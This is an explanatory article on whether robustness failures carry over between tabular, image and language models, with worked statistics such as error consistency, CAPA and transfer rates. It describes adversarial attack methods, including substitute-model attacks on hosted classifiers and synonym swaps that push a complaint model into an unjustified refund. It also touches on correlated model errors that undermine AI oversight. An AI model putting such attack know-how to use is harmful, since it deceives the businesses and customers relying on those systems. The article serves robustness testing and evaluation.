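# Do failures carry over between kinds of AI model? Choosing robustness tests for table, image and language models

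## What it means for a failure to carry over

A robustness test changes a machine-learning model's inputs in a defined way and measures how much worse its answers become. These tests matter because a model learns from past data and is then given inputs unlike most of that data, such as a blurred photograph, a letter with spelling mistakes or a loan application from a new kind of business. Researchers designed most well-known tests for one kind of model, very often an image classifier. Anyone who applies these tests to another kind of model, or uses a test report on one model to judge another, needs to know which failures carry over.

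A bank might use three models and want one robustness test for all of them. A tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, scores loan applications from rows of a table. An image classifier sorts photographs of identity documents by type and issuing country. A language model reads customers' letters of complaint and proposes a remedy. This mixture of models is ordinary. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that gradient-boosted trees made up 32% of reported uses and that transformer-based models, which include language models, made up 10%. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 73% of traditional financial institutions were at least piloting classical machine learning and 75% were at least piloting generative AI.

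### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "failures transfer" can mean that an input found to break one model, the source, also breaks another, the target. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) defines the transfer rate as the share of inputs that mislead the source model and then mislead the target as well. Failures can transfer between models with very different designs. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes inputs built to confuse deep neural networks that also confuse kernel methods, an older and quite different technique. Transfer can also be more frequent in one direction than the other. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), image changes found on one vision model made a second fail 29.8% of the time, while changes found on the second made the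 first fail 16.6% of the time.

The same-input claim also covers ordinary errors. Error consistency (κ) measures how far two models are right and wrong on the same inputs, beyond chance. This overlap can be large among language models. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted a model's failures from the most similar other model's record with an AUC of 0.88 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

A looser claim is that the same kind of change makes both models fail, even if they fail on different inputs. Blur might lower the accuracy of two image classifiers, or typing errors might lower the accuracy of two language models. Even closely related models can differ. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) added random typing errors to short requests that 41 language models had to sort by purpose. The errors lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct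 by 11.7 percentage points, but that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by only 1.3. They drew the typing errors only once, so the exact figures could change with a different set of errors.

The third possible claim is that the same testing procedure finds failures in both models, though the failures need not resemble each other. For example, altering the input step by step until the answer flips might turn up a pattern of faint noise in an image classifier and a slightly different loan term in a credit model.

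When two models take different types of input, nobody can test whether the same input breaks both. A loan application has no pixels, and the image classifier has no field for income. The bank could photograph a letter or print a table row as text, but the result would be a different input with the same content. Testing the same-change claim across input types requires a judgement about which changes correspond. Someone must decide, for example, whether a blank field in a table corresponds to a black patch on a photograph or to a word missing from a letter, and the data do not settle that. The bank's hope for a single test therefore depends mainly on the claim about procedures.

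Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. Suppose two classifiers each get 1,000 clean photographs right, and blur makes each fail on 100. Their robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the test has altered them, is 90% in both cases, so the same kind of change reduces accuracy equally in both. But the two sets of 100 failures could be identical or have no photograph in common. If the failures were independent, about ten photographs would appear in both sets. Finding one photograph that both models fail on also does not show that blur in general hurts both.

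It is more dangerous when a procedure fails to carry over, because a search that finds nothing makes the model look robust. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a tree ensemble that classifies network traffic. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), a search method first developed against neural networks, changed none of the model's 1,000 predictions. A method that accounted for the table's structure changed 89.2% of them.

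### What "model family" can mean

Test reports often state that failures carry over within a "model family", a term authors use in at least three senses. The first is input type, so that all table models form one family and all image models form another. The second is architecture, the internal design of the model. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way for a neural network, the tree ensemble XGBoost and a combination of several learners, all of which score the same financial tables. The third is developer and ancestry, as with Alibaba's Qwen models or Meta's Llama models. Ganesh and colleagues count 15 families among their 41 language models on roughly this basis.

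The difference matters when we use one model's failures to predict another's. *CritICL* (2026) compares weak and strong language models within the Qwen and Llama lines by their failure modes, which are recurring errors that a tester can describe and reproduce. Weak and strong models had similar rankings of failure modes by frequency, with rank correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama (1 would be an identical order). This supports using a small Qwen model to predict which failures will be most common in a large one. It gives no reason to expect XGBoost and a neural network to share failures just because both score loans. CCAF uses "family" even more broadly, for all of classical machine learning, which would put the bank's loan model and its document classifier in the same family.

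### The kinds of model

A decision tree is a series of branching yes-or-no questions about the columns of a table, such as whether income is below 30,000, and each path through the tree ends in a score. A random forest averages the scores of many trees. Gradient-boosted ensembles such as XGBoost and CatBoost add trees one after another, each correcting errors from earlier ones. Tree ensembles have long been the standard for tables.

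Image models have two main designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Early filters respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and, at every layer, lets each patch influence every other with learned weights, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer.

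A language model is usually a transformer as well. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its developers train it to predict the next token. The bank's model writes its proposed remedy by predicting one token after another. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so the bank could give it a scanned letter and a question about it.

The newest kind of model is the tabular foundation model. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) explains how the best-known example, TabPFN, works. Developers pretrain a transformer on large collections of synthetic tasks. The user supplies a labelled table as context, and the model predicts new rows in one pass without further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on a recent version, such models have replaced gradient-boosted trees as the strongest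 predictors on standard benchmarks, where test rows come from the same population as training rows. Vision transformers, language models and tabular foundation models belong to one architecture family but three input-type families.

### Four kinds of unusual input

An input can be unusual by accident, through a change in the world, or because somebody made it so.

| Kind of unusual input | Loan table | Identity document | Letter |
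|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption: accidental damage that leaves the right answer unchanged | A clerk leaves "years at current address" blank | The photograph is blurred | The customer makes typing errors |
| Distribution shift: a difference between training data and data in use | Interest rates rise, and instalments with them | Customers switch from flatbed scans to phone photographs | Complaints begin to concern a new product |
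| Out-of-distribution input: one from outside the population that the training data came from | A company applies to a model trained on private borrowers | A country issues a new type of passport | A letter arrives in a language absent from the training data |
| Adversarial example: an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong | An applicant adjusts the amount and term until a bad loan passes | A forger adds faint noise that changes the predicted country | A sender swaps synonyms until the model grants an unjustified refund |

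Corruptions in images of identity documents arise mostly when the image is captured. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) lists uneven lighting, blur, distorted perspective, sensor noise and compression. Testers can imitate these at graded strengths. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) applies six degradations, each at five severities, to images used in customer identity checks. Noise and blur seriously harmed some deepfake detectors, while changes in saturation and contrast did little harm to any.

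Distribution shift describes a population of inputs, whereas a single input can be out of distribution. Serban and colleagues give the example of every test image becoming brighter, which doesn't change the right answers and shouldn't change a good model's answers. The bank's document classifier routinely receives out-of-distribution inputs. *Classification of Unseen Identity Documents for Document Forensics* (2026) notes that some document types are rare or newly issued and that not every country supplies samples.

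For a classifier f, an input x with right answer y, and a size limit ε, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs under a chosen measure, which for images is often the largest change to any one pixel. Serban and colleagues point out that common remedies for distribution shift do not help against adversarial examples, which some researchers treat as one more kind of shift. A good score on blurred photographs is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle photographs that somebody has altered on purpose.

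### Two ways to search for a failure

A tester can apply a corruption directly, but has to search for an adversarial example among a vast number of harmless changes. The possible versions of an input are like points on a map, where the height of the ground is how wrong the model is. The tester starts in a valley, where the model's answer is right, and looks for high ground within a distance ε of the start.

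In gradient-based search, the tester repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the input slightly that way. This is efficient even with thousands of pixels, but it needs a differentiable model, one whose error changes smoothly with the input. It therefore works on neural networks but not on tree ensembles, whose scores stay constant until the value in some column crosses a threshold and then jump.

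Gradient-free search does not use the slope. The tester tries many points, compares the model's outputs, keeps the best point and tries again around it. This needs only the model's outputs, so it can run on any model, but it usually takes many more trials and can still find nothing. ZOO is gradient-free in that it needs no access to the model's internals, but it estimates a slope by comparing outputs at nearby points. Where the model's output is flat, the estimated slope is zero, which probably explains why ZOO changed no predictions in Silva and colleagues' experiment.

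Tree models gain little protection from their lack of a useful gradient, which arises because their output is constant between sudden jumps. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) warned that this lack might lead people to believe trees are more robust than neural networks, and showed that suitable attacks easily fool trees too. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, searched directly over combinations of leaves, the end points of the trees, changing one leaf at a time. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replaced the jumps with smooth transitions so that gradient-based search could work. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) even describes the stepped output as a weakness that makes XGBoost highly susceptible to random search guided by the model's scores.

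Anyone judging a test report should check which attacks ran on which models. Zeng and colleagues could not run their gradient-based attack on XGBoost, and they warn that the corresponding rows in their results do not measure its robustness. Without that warning, XGBoost would appear to have withstood an attack that never ran on it.

### Pixels, columns and words

A test consists of the search and a rule about which changes count as small, and that rule differs for images, tables and letters.

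Each pixel is a number in a fixed range, commonly 0 to 255, and almost any combination of values is still an image. If a tester shifts every pixel in a picture of a passport by one or two units, a person still sees the same passport. A numerical limit on the change is therefore enough to keep the input valid and the right answer unchanged.

Table columns have types, and a valid row must also obey rules called domain constraints. In the loan data in *FraudBench*, for example, the monthly instalment must equal the value that the amount, interest rate and term imply. For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, that is 332.14. A search that treats columns like pixels might raise the rate to 1.1% and leave the instalment unchanged, which produces an impossible loan because the instalment should now be about 337.90. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes systems that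 quarantine such rows before the model scores them. Newer attacks respect the constraints as they search. But even a valid change can produce a different case, with a different correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues observe that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one column, yet a rejection may then be correct.

Words are discrete, so there is no intermediate step between "I authorised the payment" and "I never authorised the payment", and the one added word reverses the complaint. Longer rewrites can also change the facts, even when the writer tries to preserve them. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. Across three decision systems, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between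 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Two other language models then audited a sample of the rewrites. One flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% of them, and the other in 11.7%. Decisions also varied among the rewrites that neither model flagged, so altered facts do not explain all of the instability. But without the audit, a tester would have counted some justified changes of decision as failures.

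## How to measure whether two models fail on the same inputs

Suppose the bank is choosing between two document classifiers, A and B. Both sort photographs into passports, identity cards, driving licences and residence permits. The bank runs them on 1,000 photographs that customers took with their phones:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
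| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A and B have the same result, both right or both wrong, on 800 of the 1,000 photographs, or 80%. High agreement doesn't by itself show that two models fail on the same inputs, because accurate models are usually both right even when their errors are unrelated. Two models with unrelated errors have the same result on about 82% of inputs if each is 90% accurate, but on only half if each is 50% accurate.

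### Correcting for chance

To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters. They call the result error consistency, κ. It starts from the agreement that two models would reach if their errors were independent. If p1 and p2 are the models' accuracies, both are right with probability p1·p2 and both are wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

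expected overlap = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

For A and B this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The observed overlap is 0.80. κ divides the excess over chance by the largest excess that would be possible if the models always agreed:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47.

Counting only the errors gives the same result. A and B share 150 errors, while chance would give 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60. For comparison, the most similar pair of convolutional networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested on line drawings had a κ of 0.79.

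*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ by describing a model that copies another's result, right or wrong, on some share of inputs and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, the share also depends on which model copies the other. By the paper's formula, a κ of 0.47 for our classifiers would mean that B copies A on 56% of photographs, or that A copies B on 43%. Real models don't copy each other this way, and κ doesn't show why their errors coincide. Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy.

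### Wrong together, but with the same answer?

κ records only whether each answer was right. On the 150 photographs that both classifiers got wrong, they might have named the same wrong document type every time or a different one every time, and κ would be 0.47 in both cases. The difference matters if the bank uses B to check A. When they give different wrong answers, the disagreement can send the photograph to a clerk, but when they give the same wrong answer nobody notices.

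*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models that pick among them at random agree with probability 1/(k − 1). With four document types, that is one third, or 50 of the 150 shared errors. If A and B gave the same wrong type on 140 of them, their agreement would be 93%. When questions have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions. It was 0.127 for one of the paper's question sets, in which most questions had ten options.

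This chance level assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. A residence permit looks more like an identity card than like a passport, so two unrelated classifiers would probably confuse the same pairs of documents. Agreement somewhat above one third is therefore weak evidence that A and B share a weakness. The measure is useless when there are only two possible answers, such as "approve" and "decline", because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. It also ignores how many errors the models share. It therefore works best alongside κ, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reports both.

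Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in one number and add the models' confidence. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for the same option and add up the products. This gives the probability that an answer drawn at random from one model's distribution matches one drawn from the other's. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
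2. Find the average probability that each model puts on the right answer, q1 and q2. The expected agreement is q1·q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2)/(k − 1), which spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.
3. Put both numbers into the formula for κ.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the first question and 0.8 and 0.2 on the second. The other gives 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.4. The right answer is the first option on the first question and the second option on the second, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong, and κ is 1. The observed agreement in CAPA is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, or 0.61. Both models give the right answer an average probability of 0.55, which makes the expected agreement 0.505. CAPA is then (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about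 0.21. It is much lower than κ because the models prefer the same options but are far from certain of them.

If a model gives no probabilities, the tester can assign a probability of 1 to the option it chose and 0 to the others. For classifiers A and B, the expected agreement is then 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. CAPA is 0.50 if they gave the same wrong answer on 140 of their shared errors and 0.29 if they did so on only 50, while κ is the same in both cases.

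Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can be low when two models are both unsure, even if they always give the same answers. For example, suppose two identical copies of a model assign a probability of 0.6 to the right option of every two-option question. Observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. It therefore helps to compute the version without probabilities as well. Free-text answers are harder to compare. Goel and colleagues suggest counting exact matches, but that treats two wordings of the same mistake as different mistakes.

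### The transfer rate of adversarial examples

κ is the same whichever model comes first, but transfer runs from a source model to a target. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, define the transfer rate as a conditional probability. For a source S, a target T, an input x with right answer y, and the altered input x′ that the attack on S produced,

transfer rate = P( T(x′) ≠ y | S(x) = y, T(x) = y, S(x′) ≠ y ).

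The tester keeps only the inputs that both models got right originally and that fooled the source model after the attack altered them. The transfer rate is the share of these altered inputs that also fool the target model.

Many published rates use a different count, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a tester attacks A on the 800 photographs that it got right, then shows the altered versions to B. B got 650 of the originals right. Among these, the attack fools A on 500, and 200 of those altered versions also fool B. The attack doesn't fool A on the other 150 of the 650, but 15 of them still fool B. B got the remaining 150 of the 800 originals wrong, and it gets all their altered versions wrong too. The attack fools A on 120 of these.

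| Photographs in the count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right before; attack fooled A | 200 / 500 | 40% |
| Attack fooled A; B's earlier errors included | 320 / 620 | 52% |
| B right before; failed attacks on A included | 215 / 650 | 33% |
| All attacked photographs | 365 / 800 | 46% |

Including photographs that B already got wrong raises the rate, because B needed no attack to fail on them. Including failed attacks lowers it in this example, because an altered photograph that did not fool A seldom fools B. A count that includes both gives 46%, which is close to the true 40% only because the two effects partly cancel.

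All four counts occur in the literature. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the "fooling rate" that corresponds to the 52%, but its glossary defines the term as the share of all images that the target misclassifies, which corresponds to the 46%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, but does not require the attack to have fooled the source, which corresponds to the 33%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues mention earlier work that used a joint probability, which would divide the 200 by all 1,000 photographs and give 20%. This figure falls whenever either model is less accurate or the attack is weaker, even if fooled inputs carry over just as often.

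The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts every altered image that the target model gets wrong, even if it didn't fool the source model. A simple one-step attack on the network ResNet-50 fooled it on 49.2% of 1,000 images, and 54.6% of the same altered images fooled another network, VGG-16. At least 54 images must therefore have fooled VGG-16 but not ResNet-50. Even if both networks had classified every original image correctly, the number of altered images that fooled both could be anywhere from 38 to 492, so the strict transfer rate, which is the share of images fooling ResNet-50 that also fooled VGG-16, could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%.

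The strict rate still depends on both how much the models have in common and how fragile the target is. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) argues that a measure of transfer should show whether a source is useful against a target regardless of the target's own robustness. A simple control is to add random noise of the same size to the photographs. If the noise alone fools B on 35% of them, a transfer rate of 40% is little evidence that B shares A's weaknesses. The size of the change also matters, because a large enough change will fool almost any model.

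### Where κ misleads

κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. The overlap between two models can't exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|, because the less accurate model must make some errors that the other does not. For A and B the limit is 0.90, which caps κ at (0.90 − 0.62)/0.38, or about 0.74, so the observed 0.47 is nearly two-thirds of the maximum. The cap is much lower when the accuracies are far apart. If blur leaves one classifier at 95% and another at 60%, κ cannot exceed 0.15, even if the weaker one fails on every photograph that the stronger one gets wrong. Robustness tests often produce such gaps, and a reader could easily mistake the low κ for evidence that the models fail on different inputs.

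κ also works poorly for very accurate models. If only one model makes errors, κ is 0, and if neither does, κ is undefined. When both make only a few errors, a single input can change κ substantially. For example, if two models each make 10 errors on 1,000 inputs, κ is about 0.49 when they share five errors and about 0.39 when they share four. For A and B, sharing one fewer error at the same accuracies would lower κ by only 0.005.

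At the other extreme, when models are guessing, their errors depend on luck. Xu and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people identified objects in distorted images. When the distortion was so strong that people did no better than chance, κ between pairs of people fell sharply. So a low κ on very damaged images may mean only that the images no longer contain enough information to identify the objects. Xu and colleagues also argue that κ is hard to interpret without a baseline, and they use κ between people as the baseline for κ between people and models. For two models, a reasonable baseline would be κ between two copies of one model trained from different random starting points.

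Most published comparisons don't take enough account of sample size. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. They also re-analysed a well-known comparison of 52 image models with people, and every model's interval overlapped with that of its neighbour in the ranking. They advise using at least 1,000 inputs and aiming for an accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%. Testers who control the strength of a corruption can usually adjust it to reach this accuracy.

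The tester can compute the interval by bootstrapping, which needs no new data. The tester draws 1,000 inputs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. For A and B, it would run from roughly 0.41 to 0.53, or from about 0.28 to 0.67 with 100 photographs in the same proportions.

These measures can mislead if wrong labels in the test set make the models look alike. Suppose two classifiers are each truly right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, but 50 of the 1,000 photographs are mislabeled. If both models are marked wrong on all 50, κ rises from 0 to about 0.31. The models would also often give the same "wrong" answer, because both would name the true document type on most of these photographs. Checking the labels of the shared errors by hand would help, but adding more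 data with the same share of wrong labels would not.

Intrinsically hard inputs have a similar effect. If two models are 95% accurate on an easy half of the inputs and 55% accurate on a hard half, with independent errors within each half, κ is about 0.21. These shared errors help predict where the second model will fail, but they aren't evidence of a weakness specific to the pair, because any two models with this pattern would show them. To look for such a weakness, a tester can compute κ separately for easy and hard inputs, or compare it with the κ of other pairs on the same inputs. The effect of hard inputs may be small in practice. Goel and colleagues found that language models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

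### Checking a published claim of shared failure

- Does the claim rest on raw agreement? If so, work out the expected overlap from the two accuracies.
- How accurate is each model on the tested inputs? Be wary of κ if either is above 90% or close to guessing. If the accuracies differ, work out the highest κ they allow.
- How many inputs did the test use, and does the report give a confidence interval?
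- If the claim is that models make the same mistakes, did anyone compare the wrong answers themselves, and with what chance level?
- For a transfer rate, did the count leave out inputs that the target already got wrong and attacks that failed on the source? How large was the change, and how often does random noise of that size fool the target?
- Did anyone check the labels of the shared errors, and do unrelated models share just as many?

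## Testing image classifiers: which failures different architectures share

Suppose a supplier offers the bank a vision transformer to replace its current document classifier, a convolutional network. The bank has a robustness report on the old model and wants to know how much of it applies to the new one. Published experiments seem to conflict on this. Classifiers with very different architectures fail on largely the same pictures when researchers distort the pictures without aiming at any particular model. But pictures altered to fool one classifier often have little effect on a classifier with another architecture.

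### Shared errors on distorted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare sixteen convolutional networks with one another and with people. All sixteen had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The networks and ten people sorted altered pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. There were three kinds of alteration:

- Line drawings kept only the edges in a photograph.
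- Silhouettes kept only the object's outline, filled with black.
- Cue-conflict images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a car with the fur of a dog.

For all three, κ was higher on average between two networks than between two people. The highest value was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, even though these networks have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Networks from the same architecture family had somewhat more similar errors on average, but κ was also high across families.

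The networks' errors were much less like people's than people's errors were like each other's. On cue-conflict images, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and is modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

The networks classified only 14% to 38% of the line drawings correctly, while individual people managed 61% to 96%. DenseNet-121 got 24% right and ResNet-18 got 20%. The formula for κ implies that these two networks were either both right or both wrong on about 93% of the 160 drawings, compared with the 66% expected by chance. DenseNet-121 must also have been right on nearly all of the drawings that ResNet-18 got right. This is weaker evidence about easier images, such as a slightly blurred passport photograph, which both networks would usually get right. With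 only 160 drawings, κ for any single pair of networks is also imprecise.

### Changing the training data or the architecture

The sixteen networks were trained on the same photographs and had broadly similar architectures, so either similarity could explain their shared errors. To separate the two, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 kinds of altered image (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). The models included vision transformers, networks trained on unlabelled images, and networks trained on up to 940 million images. On sketches, most models had high κ with one another, whatever their architecture or training objective. The main exceptions were some of the models with the most training data, including CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text and made errors more like people's.

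The researchers suggested that models share errors because they learn the same shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that usually gives the right answer in the training data but does not define the object, such as a grassy background for a cow. Any sufficiently flexible model could learn such a cue if the training data contain it. If this is right, changing the training data should lower κ more than changing the architecture. It should also matter whether the model is flexible enough to use the shortcuts. The researchers tested these predictions by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other models:

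| Model compared with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Sketches | Stylized images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Another convolutional architecture | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | A vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | Training data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | Uses only small local patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

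Stylized images are photographs repainted in the style of a painting. Across the five kinds of picture, κ with the ordinary ResNet-50 averages 0.66 for VGG-16, 0.53 for the vision transformer and 0.31 for the ResNet-50 with different training data. Changing the training data therefore lowered κ more than changing the architecture did. Silhouettes are nearly an exception, with all three values between 0.67 and 0.71. The BagNet-9 result on cue-conflict images also fits the theory poorly, because a model that sees only small patches should have a κ well below the transformer's.

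Part of the effect of training data may come from differences in accuracy. A network trained on stylized images is probably much better at recognising them, and κ cannot be high when two accuracies are far apart. If the ordinary network got 40% of the stylized images right and the other got 85%, κ could not exceed about 0.21, even if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The value of 0.09 therefore doesn't prove that different images are difficult for the two networks. The gap on sketches, 0.74 against 0.44, is probably better evidence, because neither network had trained on sketches.

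Another comparison in the same study also suggests that robustness depends on the training images. Three networks trained with SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images, coped unusually well with noise and low contrast. SimCLR randomly crops, recolours and blurs its training images. Networks trained with labels and the same random changes coped just as well, so the improvement came from the changes to the images rather than the absence of labels.

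Two models can share many errors and still differ in accuracy. When trained on the same million or so images, vision transformers classified the distorted pictures more accurately than standard convolutional networks did. More training data improved both, and the best transformer exceeded people's average accuracy across the 17 kinds of image. But people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might do better with more time.

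### How architectures diverge as distortion grows

In 2026 Xu and colleagues examined whether the similarity between models and people depends on how severe the distortion is. Blur and contrast distortions with the same setting of 5 may not make pictures equally hard, so the researchers graded each condition by how far it lowered people's accuracy. They compared 31 models with people under mild and strong distortion, leaving out pictures so damaged that people could only guess. To score similarity, they averaged κ with a measure of whether a model and a person gave the same wrong answer, then divided the result by the corresponding score between people.

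Under mild distortion, convolutional networks and vision-language models made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. Under strong distortion, vision transformers and vision-language models had similar scores, and convolutional networks scored lower than both. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its rankings, statistical tests and abstract support the order given here.

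Under strong blur and strong noise, κ between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. This may be because convolutional networks depend more on fine texture, which blur removes, while vision transformers can make more use of the coarse shapes that remain.

Xu and colleagues measured similarity to people, so their results don't give κ between a convolutional network and a transformer. But two architectures that made almost the same errors would be about equally similar to people, so the change in order suggests that their errors diverge as distortion grows. Models from the same broad group also resembled people in similar ways across the different distortions, and this grouping was much clearer under strong distortion (an effect size of 14.9) than under mild distortion (3.7), which supports the same conclusion. For the bank, a list of slightly blurred photographs that the old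 classifier got wrong is probably a better guide to the new one than a list of very blurred ones.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training. All the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers were trained on the same version of ImageNet, but the vision-language models were trained on far more data. The vision-language models were also variants of CLIP and BLIP, early models that link images with captions, so their results may not apply to current assistants that answer questions about a photograph.

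### Attacks that often stay within an architecture

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reports an early measurement of how far deliberately optimised images carry over between networks. A gradient-free search changed simple patterns at random and kept those that a network labelled most confidently. People could not recognise the resulting abstract patterns, but the network labelled them as objects such as a starfish or a baseball, often with near certainty. The researchers made 1,000 such images against each of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images made against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those made against AlexNet.

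Nguyen and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence that fooling images generalise, since two networks choosing at random among 1,000 labels would agree on about 0.1% of images. But two copies of one architecture with different random starting points agreed on 62.8% and 65.9%, so much of the effect was lost when the architecture changed. These figures are not strictly transfer rates, because an abstract pattern has no correct label.

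Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that failures could cross much larger differences in design. They trained five kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits:

- a neural network
- logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes
- a decision tree
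- a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the label of the most similar training examples

They then altered digits to fool each model and tested the other models on them. Transfer was common but very uneven. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Depending on which model the digits were altered to fool, error rates ranged from 47.20% to 89.29% for the decision tree and from 0.82% to 38.27% for the neural network. A vote among the five models gave limited protection and was wrong on up to 44.14% of the altered digits.

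These rates are hard to compare with later ones. The digits were small grey images, and the main attack could change each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The attack on the decision tree made much smaller changes than the others, averaging 1.05% against about 11.5%, which probably reduced transfer from the tree. But the experiment shows that failures can spread between models with different architectures.

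Papernot and colleagues also showed how an attacker can create a suitable source model. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon and another hosted by Google, and trained a logistic regression model to imitate the answers. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the images altered to fool the imitation, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. So an attacker doesn't need to find an existing model that resembles the bank's.

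Vision transformers became an alternative to convolutional networks a few years later. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, compared them with two groups of convolutional networks: ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which train on a very large image collection before they learn the task at hand. The transformers had the same kind of preliminary training. For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three gradient-based attacks on the source and reported the highest share that fooled the target. They used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as well as ImageNet:

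| Source | Target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT network | Large vision transformer | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| Large vision transformer | BiT network | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Smaller vision transformer | Large vision transformer | 88.9% | 93.2% | 39.6% |
| Smaller ResNet | Larger ResNet | 87.2% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| BiT network | Smaller ResNet | 7.0% | 4.9% | 24.7% |
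| Smaller ResNet | BiT network | 22.5% | 31.4% | 55.3% |

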